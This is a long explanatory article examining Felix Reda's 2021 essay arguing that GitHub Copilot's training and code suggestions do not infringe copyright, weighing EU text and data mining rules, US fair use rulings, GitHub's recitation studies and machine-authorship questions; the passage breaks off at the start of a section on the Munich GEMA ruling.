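# Felix Reda's argument that GitHub Copilot does not infringe copyright

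## What was GitHub Copilot, and what did Felix Reda say about it?

GitHub Copilot is an AI tool that suggests code to programmers as they type. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, announced it in June 2021. Within days, many developers of free software (software that anyone may run, study, change and share) objected that its model had been trained on their code. In July 2021 Felix Reda, a German copyright reformer and former Member of the European Parliament, responded in an essay titled "GitHub Copilot is not infringing your copyright". Reda (2021) argued that copyright law allows both the training and the suggestions, and that free-software developers who want the law to forbid either are working against their own cause.

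### Copilot at its launch

Programmers use GitHub's website to store and share code in project folders called repositories, which their owners can keep private or make public. On 29 June 2021 GitHub (2021) opened a technical preview of Copilot to a limited number of users. It called the tool an "AI pair programmer", after the practice of two programmers sharing one screen. When a programmer writes the start of a function, or a comment describing what the function should do, Copilot suggests a continuation, which may be one line or the whole function. The programmer can accept, edit or ignore the suggestion. GitHub planned to charge for Copilot after the test phase, and Daws (2021) listed that plan among the critics' complaints in a report on the dispute on 6 July. Paid subscriptions for individual developers began in June 2022.

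The suggestions came from Codex, a version of OpenAI's text generator GPT-3 trained on far more public source code. During training, the model predicts each fragment of text from the fragments before it, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct prediction more likely. The trained model then writes by predicting one fragment after another. On the blog TechnoLlama, the lawyer Andres Guadamuz compared the result to a phone's autocomplete. Copilot generated its suggestions rather than looking up a matching file and pasting from it, but it could still reproduce word for word a passage that appeared often in the training data. GitHub acknowledged that this sometimes happened.

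OpenAI had to copy the code to train on it, and Copilot might then copy some of it into someone else's program.

GitHub's description of the training data, which TechnoLlama quotes, mentioned English text and "source code from publicly available sources, including code in public repositories on GitHub". For Python alone, OpenAI drew 159 gigabytes of code from 54 million public repositories. "Public" here only means that anyone can see the code. Some of it carries a free-software licence, and some carries no licence, which means the author has given no general permission to reuse it. GitHub apparently excluded neither kind. Tsai's *GitHub Copilot and Copyright* relays a July 2021 report by Nora Tindall that GitHub's support staff had confirmed in an email that the company used all public GitHub code whatever its licence. That report is second-hand, but it agrees with Linux Magazine's *The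 latest challenge to copyleft*, and Reda also assumed that the training data included code under copyleft licences.

### Copyright and copyleft

Anyone who writes an original program immediately owns the copyright in it, without registering anything. The owner can forbid others to copy the program, distribute it, or make a derivative work, which is a new work based on an existing one, such as a translation or a modified program. Copyright covers the way a programmer has written something but not the underlying idea or method, and the law also allows certain uses without permission. For everything else, a user needs a licence, which is the owner's permission on stated terms.

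A conventional software company uses that power to restrict its customers. They may run the program but not pass it on or alter it, and they usually never see the source code, the human-readable text the programmers wrote. Copyleft is a licensing method that uses the same power for the opposite purpose. The owner lets anyone copy and change the work, as long as any copies or derivative works they pass on carry the same terms. The best-known copyleft software licence is the GNU General Public License, or GPL.

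If a programmer releases an image editor under the GPL, a company may take it without paying, improve it and sell the improved version. But the company must give its buyers the source code and let them copy, change and resell the program. If it refuses, it has broken the condition of its permission, and the programmer can sue it for copyright infringement. Reda admires this approach and describes it as a way of using copyright, "the sharp sword for the content industry", to keep culture and innovation open.

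According to TechnoLlama, only about 20 per cent of open-source projects used one of the GPL's two main versions in 2017. Most projects used permissive licences such as MIT and Apache, which let a company build the code into a closed product as long as it keeps the copyright and licence notices. Copilot's suggestions arrived without such notices, so authors who had chosen permissive licences also had reason to complain, though they had less at stake.

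The GPL is enforced through the threat of a copyright suit, so its copyleft conditions apply only where copyright does. Version 3 defines modifying a work as copying from it or adapting it "in a fashion requiring copyright permission". A programmer who learns a technique from a GPL program and then writes a new program in their own way has no obligation to the original author, but one who pastes in a hundred distinctive lines probably has to comply with the whole licence. Much of the argument over Copilot is about which of these two programmers it resembles, and the answer may differ from one suggestion to the next.

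### The charge of laundering

On 30 June 2021, the day after Copilot launched, a software developer who goes by eevee wrote that GitHub had admitted to training it on large amounts of GPL code. Eevee asked how this was not "a form of laundering open source code into commercial works", which became the best-known phrase of the dispute. Eevee also called the assurance that Copilot does not usually reproduce exact chunks of code "not very satisfying".

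In the sequence the metaphor describes, a programmer publishes code under the GPL, and OpenAI trains a model on it along with a great deal of other code. A second programmer, at a company that keeps its source secret, accepts a suggestion that draws on the first programmer's work. The suggestion carries no name or licence, so the second programmer can't tell that any conditions applied, and the company ships it in a closed product. Linux Pro Magazine's *The Latest Challenge to Copyleft* goes further, warning that if GitHub was right about the law, Copilot would be a way to sneak copyleft code into proprietary programs, and copyleft licences would stop working. The critics mainly feared losing the obligation to share; money was a side issue, since the GPL allows people to sell software.

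It is less clear whether eevee was making a legal claim, but Guadamuz understood eevee to mean that everything Copilot writes derives from the GPL code in its training data and must therefore carry the GPL. Guadamuz strongly disagreed with that view. In *Is GitHub a derivative work of GPL'd software?*, DeVault (2021) also treated the matter as a question about the licence, and disclosed having founded a GitHub competitor. Rian Hunter, whom Tsai quotes, objected to the training itself as "unauthorized and unlicensed".

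But eevee later commented under Reda's essay that whether Copilot infringed was "almost immaterial", because an individual developer was hardly going to sue Microsoft, or every programmer who used the tool. Eevee objected instead that GitHub had taken code "explicitly licensed to prevent its exploitation by commercial and proprietary interests" and offered the product to exactly those interests. Eevee also denied wanting to expand copyright. That matters for judging the essay, since Reda's warning applies to people who want copyright to stop Copilot. Some people did want that, as Hunter's objection suggests, but eevee, who wrote the most quoted complaint, apparently did not.

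### Felix Reda and the essay

When the essay appeared, Reda (he/they) was working at the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF, the Society for Civil Rights), a German organisation that brings lawsuits to defend fundamental rights. In 2020 they had started control ©, GFF's project on copyright and freedom of communication. They sat in the European Parliament for the German Pirate Party from 2014 to 2019 and worked mainly on copyright reform. According to GFF's profile page *Felix Reda*, they drafted the Reda Report, the Parliament's evaluation of the 2001 EU copyright directive. They then followed the next round of reform as shadow rapporteur, the member who handles a bill for one of the Parliament's political groups.

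That round produced the copyright directive of 2019, and the essay's argument about training in Europe relies on one of its provisions. Reda therefore knew the text unusually well. They were also partisan, as a leading opponent of the article that critics expected to force platforms to install upload filters. Their degree is in political science and journalism rather than law.

Reda published the essay first in German, on the technology news site heise online, and then in a slightly modified English version on their own website. The English version was out by 6 July 2021, when Daws reported on it, so Copilot was at most a week old when Reda wrote about it. Reports from that time give Reda's former first name, Julia. The essay addresses the free-software community, especially the people Reda calls "copyleft enthusiasts", and Reda writes as an ally who thinks they are making a mistake. Reda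 says they are astonished that this community is calling for the broadest possible reading of copyright.

Reda now works for GitHub. They became its Director of Developer Policy in March 2024, according to Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, on whose board they sit. They had published the essay about two years and eight months earlier. By early 2026, their title was Senior Director of Developer Policy, according to FOSDEM's speaker page *Felix Reda*.

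### How the argument runs

Reda makes two legal claims, one about training and one about output, and a political claim about what free-software developers should want. The essay opens with the politics, but the reasoning is easier to follow with the law first. On training it goes like this:

1. Reading and processing information needs no permission. A person who takes a book off the shelf in a bookshop and starts to read infringes nothing.
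2. A computer cannot process a text without copying it, and copying is an act that copyright controls. This technical fact is the only reason training raises a copyright question at all.
3. Lawmakers and courts have exempted such copying. In the EU the exemption is the 2019 rule on text and data mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of text or data), from which rightsholders can withdraw their works where the mining is commercial. In the US it is fair use, a defence that excuses some unlicensed copying.
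4. So scraping public code to train a model is lawful, "regardless of the licence used".

The last step holds because a licence is a permission, and nobody needs permission for an act the law already allows. OpenAI did not follow the GPL's conditions, but those conditions apply only to acts that need the licence.

On output, Reda answers two separate objections. One concerns the short snippets that Copilot sometimes reproduces from its training data. Copyright protects an excerpt only if the excerpt itself meets the threshold of originality, the minimum of creative choice that the law demands, and Reda thinks Copilot's snippets are unlikely to meet it. The other objection is much broader, that all of Copilot's output derives from the training data. Here Reda reasons from the nature of authorship:

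1. A derivative work must first of all be a work.
2. Only a human creator can produce a work in the legal sense.
3. Copilot is a machine.
4. So the code it generates is not a work, and cannot be a derivative work either. It belongs to the public domain, where anyone may use it.

Reda's political claim is that critics who want copyright to stop Copilot are asking for copyright owners to have more power, which would harm the open culture copyleft is meant to promote. Reda argues that developers need copyleft licences mainly because owners already have so much power to forbid uses of their work, but grants that the licences would still be useful for making people publish their modified source code. Increasing that power would help every owner, and far more owners use it to restrict copying than to guarantee sharing.

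Some of these claims could be right even if others are wrong. A court could hold that OpenAI trained Codex lawfully and still find that a particular suggestion copies somebody's function. The political claim is more vulnerable because it depends on the legal ones. If existing law already forbids some of what Copilot does, then critics who invoke it are asking for enforcement, and Reda can no longer accuse them of wanting to extend copyright. The legal claims do not depend on the political one, since Copilot could be entirely lawful even if stronger copyright would benefit free software.

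Reda states the conclusions about training and machine authorship without qualification, but says only "unlikely" about snippets. That part of the case depends on how much code Copilot repeats and how distinctive that code is. Reda relied on GitHub's own FAQ for the fact that Copilot repeats any code.

Reda argues only that Copilot's training and output do not violate copyright, and does not defend GitHub's conduct, writing that "One may find both ethically reprehensible". They also name Microsoft among the companies that would gain most if the law began to protect machine-made works. This concession leaves the later form of eevee's complaint mostly intact, because a developer can accept every legal step in the essay and still think that GitHub mistreated the people who wrote the code.

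## Does training on public code need the authors' permission?

Training on public code probably does not require the authors' permission in the EU, unless they have opted out. In the US it depends on fair use, and the trial judges who have ruled on AI training disagree about how far that defence goes. Reda's argument was stronger for Europe than for the US. The essay treats the US question as "clear", although no court had decided it in 2021.

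### From the hearing aid to the 2019 directive

Reda's reader in the bookshop makes no copy, but a computer has to copy a work to read it. A law that required permission for every copy would forbid many things nobody objects to. For example, Reda says, people who listen to music through digital hearing aids would need a licence for the copies inside the device. Internet providers would need licences for every protected work their customers send one another.

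The EU exempted copies of this kind in its copyright directive of 2001. Reda overstates the exemption when he writes that the EU did so "without restriction". Article 5(1) covers only copies that are transient or incidental, form an essential part of a technical process and have no economic significance of their own. They must also serve either to transmit the work or to enable a lawful use. Hearing aids easily meet these conditions, but a training set fails them because developers store it and reuse it.

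Researchers had already run into this limit. To search thousands of articles for a pattern, they first had to store the articles in what Reda calls a reference corpus. Academic publishers tried to prevent that by contract or by technical means, even where a university had paid for access. Reda says the publishers wanted researchers to read only "with their own eyes". European research associations responded with a campaign called "The Right to Read is the Right to Mine", and the 2019 directive allowed lasting copies for text and data mining (TDM).

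The campaign explains why the EU has a text and data mining exception, but does not fully explain why a company like OpenAI may use it. The European Commission's 2016 proposal covered only research organisations. Negotiators later added the exception for everyone else.

### Which rule covers code

Article 3 of the 2019 directive lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works they can lawfully access in order to mine them for scientific research. Rightsholders can't opt out, and a contract term that forbids such mining has no effect. Article 4 lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for mining, including for profit, and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. It does not apply if the rightsholder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner", which for works online means in machine-readable form.

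Only Article 4 covers computer programs. It limits the rights to copy and alter a program under the EU's 2009 software directive, and Article 3 does not. A university laboratory that mines source code therefore has to rely on the same article as Microsoft, and programmers can opt out of the laboratory's mining too. Reda presents the opt-out as a condition on commercial mining, which is right for books and journal articles but not for code. This makes no difference for Copilot, because OpenAI could only have used Article 4 anyway.

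Public repositories meet Article 4's requirement of lawful access because the directive's preamble treats content that is freely available online as lawfully accessible. The article therefore covers even repositories without a licence.

The timing is less favorable to Reda's argument. A directive works through national laws, which member states had until 7 June 2021 to pass. According to OpenAI's paper on Codex, the company collected its Python code in May 2020. Most member states did not yet have the Article 4 exception then, so it may not have covered any copying OpenAI did inside the EU. This affects only the first collection, and any company that trains on public code in the EU today can rely on Article 4.

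### Is a GPL notice an opt-out?

Releasing code under the GPL sets conditions on its use but does not reserve it from mining. Those conditions do not apply to copying that a statutory exception already allows, and version 3 acknowledges "rights of fair use or other equivalent". Version 2, from 1991, has no clause on mining.

Version 3 of the GPL lets people copy code "without conditions" if they do not pass the copies on to others. An AI company that copies GPL code onto its own servers and trains a model there arguably already has the author's permission, and so would not need a copyright exception. This argument does not work for a repository without a licence.

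The form of a GPL notice is less of a problem than its content. Software easily recognises the standard licences, and GitHub detects and displays them. The directive's preamble mentions a website's terms and conditions as one way to opt out. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that an adviser to the EU's highest court has accepted that terms of use may be enough if current web crawlers can reliably interpret them. So a licence that expressly ruled out text and data mining might well count as an opt-out. Reda's phrase "regardless of the licence used" holds for the GPL, but not for every possible licence.

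German courts have considered how readable an opt-out must be. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had used Kneschke's pictures to build datasets for AI training. The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024 under the research exception and, as the law firm REVERA notes, did not decide whether the commercial exception in Article 4 applied. In December 2025, the Hamburg Higher Regional Court upheld the dismissal on appeal and considered the commercial exception. It found that Kneschke had not shown that a reservation in ordinary English was machine-readable with the technology of 2021. Copilot launched that year, so an opt-out in a prose README file would probably have failed too.

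Reda's example of an opt-out is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists what crawlers may not visit. But a programmer who keeps code on GitHub cannot edit GitHub's robots.txt. One commenter under the essay called Copilot immoral partly because it came "without any way to have your code opt-out". Programmers could host their code elsewhere, but if it is under the GPL, any user may upload a copy to GitHub. Cornelißen also mentions a new shared robots.txt signal against AI training, which OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect. It arrived in late 2026, more than five years after Copilot.

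### The Advocate General's opinion

The Court of Justice of the European Union has not yet ruled on AI training, but it has received advice on it. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher sued over Google's Gemini chatbot, citing its summary of an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Like Company told the Court it claims no copyright in its articles. It relies instead on press publishers' separate EU right over the online use of their publications.

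Two of the four questions that the Hungarian court sent to Luxembourg concerned training. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose job is to propose a solution to the judges, advised them to answer neither. The Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (CJEU, 2026), gives two reasons: nobody had shown that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication. Szpunar therefore considers both questions hypothetical and inadmissible, but he discusses them anyway. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) warns that on such matters it will sometimes express "a provisional view only".

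That view largely supports Reda. Szpunar finds that training a language model on works involves reproducing them, so a developer needs either permission or an exception. Reda started from the same premise, and Verfassungsblog (2025) also described unlicensed copying for training as generally illegal unless an exemption applies. Szpunar concludes from the wording, context and purpose of Article 4 that its text and data mining exception generally applies. The directive defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data "in order to generate information", including patterns, trends and correlations. Training fits that definition fairly well, since a model learns patterns in text.

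Szpunar applies the two conditions in Article 4. Developers must have lawful access to the works, which in Cornelißen's summary rules out using obvious pirate sites or circumventing technical barriers. They must also respect machine-readable opt-outs. This reasoning doesn't depend on the works being news articles, so it should also apply to code.

The Article 4 exception must also pass the three-step test, which Reda's essay does not discuss. Under that test, an exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightsholder's legitimate interests. Szpunar examines each requirement and finds no reason to read Article 4 more narrowly.

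The economic premises are the weakest part of the opinion. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) counts 34 points that make claims about the market, 18 of which cite no source. Szpunar grants that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. But he also notes that individual licensing would be costly to arrange and that copyright does not protect authors against competition as such. Judges with real figures for lost revenue might weigh these arguments differently, but free-software authors would struggle to supply such figures because most sell no licences.

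The opinion does not bind the Court, although AFP's *IA* (2026) reports that the judges usually follow such advice. The judges have begun to deliberate, and AFP expects a judgment within about six months of the opinion. That judgment may not settle the training question. The European Copyright Society had urged the Court to be cautious because it considered the facts of the case murky. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* described the link between the training question and the facts as "spurious at best". Eleonora Rosati, a copyright professor whose work Szpunar cites, said in Stockholm University's *When AI builds on others' works* (2026) that Szpunar had warned against drawing overly broad conclusions from the opinion.

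### Is training a generative model really mining?

Tim Dornis, a copyright scholar, and Sebastian Stober, a computer scientist, argued in a 2024 German study that the exception was never meant for generative AI. They say mining extracts information about works, such as how often a word occurs or which genes appear together in medical papers. Training a generative model, in their view, also uses the way authors express themselves, which copyright protects, and the result can compete with those authors.

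Like Company made a cruder version of the argument. According to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright*, the company said that training falls outside the exception because it causes economic harm and serves no legitimate scientific research. Its point about research confuses the two articles, because Article 4 does not require a research purpose. Harm does matter under the three-step test, and *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* argues that the test should take account of AI outputs that substitute for the originals.

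The history partly supports Dornis and Stober, since the campaigners of the 2010s wanted to analyse journal articles, not to produce new ones. But the legislators chose a wide definition, and according to the preamble, mining also serves "the development of new applications or technologies". The EU's AI Act of 2024 obliged providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting Article 4 opt-outs. That duty would make little sense if Article 4 did not apply to training such models. The AI Act can't change what the 2019 directive means, but it is good evidence of how EU legislators understood the directive five years later.

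A better objection is that the exception covers less than Copilot needs. Article 4 excuses copies made for mining, and a finished model that still contains somebody's code may be a further copy with a different purpose. Szpunar discusses the trained model separately from the copying before and during training. The law firm Hannes Snellman reports that a Munich court had already refused the exception for song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised. In *Class action against GitHub Copilot*, farnz (2022), a commenter on the Linux news site LWN, had made much the same distinction about Copilot, arguing that the directive permits ingesting public material but does not prevent a court from finding that the model or its output infringes.

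American law has no settled answer about the model either. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) predict that under current law, US courts will most likely treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract from it, though they find this unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley has represented Meta, Anthropic and Stability AI in copyright cases, though by July 2026 he had no clients.) If they are right, a model could infringe the copyright in a few famous programs in its training data but not in most of the rest.

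### Did Google Books make it clear?

Copyright law is territorial, so if OpenAI, an American company, made its copies in the US, American law decides whether they infringed. Reda addresses American law in only one sentence, saying that scraping falls under fair use and that this has been clear "at least since the Google Books case".

Google had scanned more than 20 million library books, most of them without asking the copyright owners. Users could search the full text, but if the owner hadn't given permission, they saw only snippets of a few lines. Google also blocked parts of every book from display. The Authors Guild sued. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled for Google, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

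US judges weigh four factors in a fair-use case: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. In *Google Books*, purpose and market effect mattered most. Google had copied whole books, but it did so to help people find information about them, and the snippets it showed were a poor substitute for reading the book. The ruling shows that copying millions of entire works for a computer to process can be fair use, which was valuable support for OpenAI. But the judges wrote that the dispute "tests the boundaries of fair use", so the ruling is not a good basis for calling a quite different product clearly lawful.

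Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a US charity that supports free-software projects, objected that Google Books was about search, whereas Copilot writes new code. A search result sends the reader to the book, but a programmer who accepts a suggestion from Copilot may never learn that the original program exists. Kuhn also pointed out that fair use is a defence that the party that copied has to prove in court, and GitHub had not done so.

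Reda could have cited a more recent case about code. In April 2021, three months before the essay, the Supreme Court decided in *Google v. Oracle* that Google had made fair use of about 11,500 lines of Oracle's Java code in Android. The majority stressed that programs are largely functional, which makes fair use easier to establish for them than for novels. But Google had copied those lines so that programmers who knew Java could use their skills on a new platform. The Court did not consider whether a company may copy millions of complete programs to train a model that generates code.

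### The American rulings of 2025

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on the training of language models. Both cases concerned books, and the AI company won on the training question in each.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training the Claude models on books was highly transformative and therefore fair use. He compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces competing books. His comparison is close to Reda's bookshop analogy because it treats training as a kind of reading. Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated books to keep in a permanent library, and Alsup held that this was not fair use. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

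In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but rejected Alsup's comparison of training a model to teaching children to write. He thought teaching children was nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works. He also thought that training without permission would be unlawful in many cases, because huge amounts of machine-written text could ruin the market for the originals. Meta won because the plaintiffs had "made the wrong arguments" and brought too little evidence of that harm.

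*Bartz* helps Reda's argument because OpenAI did not have to take public code from a pirate site. It helps less with copied output, because the authors in *Bartz* did not allege that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books, whereas Copilot's critics complained about copied code from the first week. Free-software authors would find Chhabria's test hard to meet, because they would need to show harm to a market in which many of them charge nothing. However, in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), another federal appeals court recognised that authors can gain economically from releasing code under open licences, for example through reputation and improvements by others. A programmer could argue that Copilot removes those gains by hiding where the code came from.

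By contrast, a third judge, Stephanos Bibas, rejected fair use in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* in February 2025. Ross had trained a legal search tool on material from Thomson Reuters's Westlaw service. The tool generated no text, but it competed directly with Westlaw. In June 2025 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed to hear Ross's appeal.

These are trial-court decisions, which do not bind other judges, and the settlement in *Bartz* meant that no appeals court would review Alsup's reasoning. Lemley and Cooper count more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI. The developers who sued GitHub over Copilot in 2022 did not allege ordinary copyright infringement, so their case did not test fair use. Judges' rulings have so far been fairly consistent with Reda's prediction about American law, but it was wrong to call the matter "clear" in 2021 and would still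 be wrong now.

### Permission in GitHub's terms of service

John and Daniel Rothchild suggest in *Copyright Implications of the Use of Code Repositories*, a paper published by the Free Software Foundation, that GitHub may not need to rely on fair use if its users have already given permission. Everyone who puts code on GitHub accepts terms that let the company "store, archive, parse, and display" it and make incidental copies "as necessary to provide the Service". The terms define the Service to include everything GitHub provides, and the Rothchilds point out that this includes Copilot. They conclude that the terms may permit GitHub to train on the code and to output portions of it.

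This argument has gaps. Users give this permission to GitHub and its legal successors, but OpenAI trained Codex. Users also can't give permission for code they don't have the rights to, and many repositories contain GPL code written by other people, who may never have opened a GitHub account. A programmer who signed up in 2012 to store code would be surprised that "parse" covered training a commercial code generator, although courts often hold people to standard terms they didn't think through. The terms might defeat a claim by a user who wrote everything in their own repository, but they can't cover the whole training set.

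## Can Copilot's output infringe the copyright in the code it learned from?

Copilot's output can infringe when it repeats a passage original enough for copyright to protect. Reda is probably right that most suggestions contain no such passage. Reda also argues that a machine's output can't be a derivative work because machines create no works, but that argument does not excuse suggestions that repeat a protected passage.

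### How short is too short?

Reda gives "i = i+1", which adds one to a counter, as an example of code that nobody can own. Programmers constantly write that line without copying anyone, and there is hardly another sensible way to write it. He thinks the short snippets that Copilot repeats are also likely to fall below the threshold of originality.

The leading EU case is *Infopaq*, from 2009. Infopaq, a Danish media-monitoring company, searched newspaper articles for its customers' keywords and printed each hit with the five words before and after it, eleven words in all. The Court of Justice held that copyright does not protect single words, but may protect an eleven-word extract if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation. It left the Danish courts to decide whether Infopaq's extracts did. A short excerpt is therefore less likely to be original, but its length alone does not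 make it safe to copy.

The EU applies the same standard to programs. In *SAS Institute v World Programming* (2012), the Court added that copyright does not cover what a program does or the programming language it uses. A programmer's choices therefore count only where the task leaves room for choice, so copyright does not protect "i = i+1" but may protect a long, idiosyncratic function.

An American case fits Reda's argument less well. At the *Oracle v. Google* trial in 2012, a jury found that Google had infringed Oracle's copyright by copying rangeCheck, a nine-line function that checks whether a position falls inside a list. Judge Alsup, who also programs, said he had written such code many times. An appeals court still upheld the verdict, although the parties agreed on zero damages.

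Reda also points out that two authors may write the same trivial statement independently. Independent creation is a complete defence to a copyright claim, because copyright forbids only copying. The defence would be hard to use when Copilot's output matches a long passage of existing code, because that code was in the training data.

### How often does Copilot repeat code?

GitHub had already measured this when Reda wrote. *GitHub Copilot research recitation* (GitHub, 2021) examined 453,780 Python suggestions that Copilot made during an internal trial with nearly 300 employees. The suggestions covered 396 "user weeks", meaning weeks in which one person used Copilot for Python.

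A program first searched for suggestions that shared a run of at least 60 "words" with the training data. Brackets and punctuation marks counted as words, so a run of 60 is about six average lines. The search found 473 suggestions, or about 0.1 per cent of those checked, a figure that TechnoLlama and others repeated. A GitHub researcher then removed near-duplicates, which left 185, and set aside 144 more as repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or the obvious way to do a common task. The researcher considered the remaining 41 to be real recitations, about one for every ten user weeks.

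That supports Reda's view that copying was rare, but if each programmer received one recitation every ten weeks, a million programmers would receive about 100,000 a week. The search also missed shorter matches and would have missed a copied function if Copilot had changed the variable names often enough.

GitHub found that the passages Copilot recited were mostly popular code. All 41 appeared in at least ten files, and 35 of them in more than a hundred. GitHub described this as quoting "code that everybody quotes". Popularity makes a passage easier for a model to memorise, but it does not affect whether the passage is original. A passage may appear in a hundred files because one programmer wrote something distinctive and others copied it, perhaps under a licence that required them to keep the author's name.

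In *Introducing code referencing for GitHub Copilot*, GitHub (2023) reported that less than one per cent of suggestions matched public code and that the matches were unevenly spread. GitHub may have counted shorter matches than it did in 2021, so the figure doesn't show that copying had increased. The new feature listed the repositories containing matching code and their licences, so programmers could find out whom to credit. GitHub also offers an optional filter that blocks matches longer than about 150 characters.

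In *LiCoEval*, Weiwei Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 language models from several companies. They counted only code too similar to an existing open-source program to have plausibly been created independently. Among the best models, between 0.88 and 2.01 per cent of the generated code met that standard. Most models also failed to name the right licence, especially for copyleft code. These rates can't be compared directly with GitHub's, because the models date from 2024 or earlier and a benchmark does not reproduce ordinary office use, but they suggest that the problem was not limited to the first Copilot.

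### The Quake III function

The most famous example of copying appeared within days of Copilot's launch. The programmer Armin Ronacher typed the beginning of a function from the 1999 video game *Quake III Arena*, and Copilot supplied the rest, including the original programmers' comments. The game's developer, id Software, had released the source code under the GPL in 2005.

The function is about a dozen lines long and quickly estimates 1/√x, which games need for calculating light and reflections. When the bits that store a decimal number x are read as a whole number, that whole number roughly tracks the logarithm of x. Halving the logarithm and reversing its sign gives the logarithm of 1/√x. So the function shifts the bits one place to the right, which halves the whole number, and subtracts the result from the constant 0x5f3759df. This produces a first estimate, y, which the function improves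 by calculating y × (1.5 − 0.5xy²).

Copyright does not depend on how hard code is to write, though one commenter under Reda's essay thought the function obviously deserved protection because "very few people could write it". However clever the method and the constant are, anyone may use them, and a programmer who does has few ways to write the calculation. That leaves the layout, the variable names and the comments, one of which reads "evil floating point bit level hacking", as candidates for protection. The comments are the most personal part because the program would run without them.

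It is also unclear who wrote the function. John Carmack, id's lead programmer, said he did not write it, and in 2006 the journalist Rys Sommefeldt traced the method to engineers working in the 1980s. If id took the code from someone else, it may not have owned the copyright in the code it released under the GPL.

In *If Software is My Copilot, Who Programmed My Software?*, Kuhn (2022) thought the example looked like infringement on its face. A court might agree if it considered the function and comments together, but the case for infringement is weaker than the example's fame suggests. The example does show that Copilot can repeat more than lines like "i = i+1".

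Copilot also added an incorrect licence notice. DeVault (2022), in *GitHub Copilot and open source laundering*, pointed out that the notice named an author, V. Petkov, who had not written the code, and set much weaker conditions than the GPL. A programmer who followed the notice would still have broken the real licence. DeVault acknowledged that Ronacher's prompt had been designed to produce the function, but thought another description could produce it by accident.

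### "Where there is no creator, there is no work"

Reda answers critics who call everything Copilot writes a derivative work by arguing that code without a human author is not a work at all.

However, something can infringe copyright without being a work. A photocopier has no creativity and a photocopy is not a new work, but photocopying a novel and selling the copies is infringement. A copyright owner can forbid reproduction as well as adaptation. Even for adaptation, the EU's software directive does not require the result to be a work. It gives the owner control over any "alteration of a computer program and the reproduction of the results thereof".

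Boddie (2021), in *GPLed code on github (given the copilot controversy)*, illustrated the objection with compilers and machine translation. A compiler automatically turns source code into a runnable program, yet, Boddie argued, nobody thinks this puts the program in the public domain. Boddie also wished good luck to anyone who relied on Reda's theory to publish a machine translation of a Harry Potter book. A commenter under the essay proposed training a model on the Beatles until it memorised the songs, known as overfitting, and releasing its 99 per cent identical output "for the public domain".

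Reda could reply that a Beatles song easily passes the threshold of originality, so the essay's point about snippets already allows for infringement. That is the best way to read the essay, but it makes machine authorship irrelevant to the defence. A suggestion may infringe only if it contains protected expression, whether a human or a machine produced it. farnz treats people the same way, saying that reading code does not infringe but reproducing memorised chunks of it can.

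Reda's argument does explain who owns the new parts of Copilot's output, and on that point he is broadly right, including about the US. The Copyright Office confirmed in January 2025 that copyright requires human authorship, and a federal appeals court in Washington reached the same conclusion that March in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. According to the Free Software Foundation Europe's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026), the Copyright Office does not treat a prompt as enough for authorship, because the user doesn't control how the system expresses the idea. A programmer who substantially rewrites or arranges the output can own that contribution.

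Some countries do protect computer-generated works. British law treats the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. Ireland has a similar provision, so Reda's statement that copyright has "only ever" applied to intellectual creations is too broad even within the EU. Ukraine grants a separate right in computer-generated output, which can belong to the program's owner or its user. None of these laws permits copying somebody else's code. FSFE likewise warns that machine-made code can infringe an existing copyright even if it has no copyright of its own.

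### Can many small pieces add up?

Eevee thought the debate about verbatim snippets was a distraction. If somebody interleaved the sentences of two novels, eevee argued, the result would never share more than a few consecutive words with either book, yet nobody could seriously deny that it derived from them.

The conclusion is right, but the example is closer to verbatim copying than eevee supposed. It contains every sentence of both novels, and many of those sentences are longer than the eleven words at issue in Infopaq. A better example of eevee's worry would be a program that Copilot rewrote in another programming language, with new names but the same detailed structure. Such a program could infringe without sharing any lines with the original, and GitHub's search for identical runs would not have found it. Reda discusses snippets and then output in general, but does not separately address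 this case.

On the FSFE's mailing list, a poster called marc objected that Reda considers only how short each snippet is, when inserting lots of snippets is "*all* that copilot does". jahoti (2021) replied in the same thread that rearranging snippets is not in itself infringement, or else everything written in English would infringe the copyright of dictionary publishers. The comparison fails if the snippets are original enough to be protected by copyright, or if enough of them come from one program to reproduce its structure. jahoti left open whether Copilot's output was derivative and expected missing licence notices to become "a nightmare".

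Marc's description of Copilot was also inaccurate, because Copilot generates code one fragment at a time. Even where it does combine other people's code, each author would have to prove that it copied protected material from their own program. Boddie suspected that Microsoft's lawyers were relying on this difficulty, and recalled that a claim against the software company VMware over code from the Linux kernel had failed because of a similar problem.

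### The Munich judgment on song lyrics

GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had memorised and produced largely word for word in answer to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025 the Munich I Regional Court found for GEMA on the main copyright claims.

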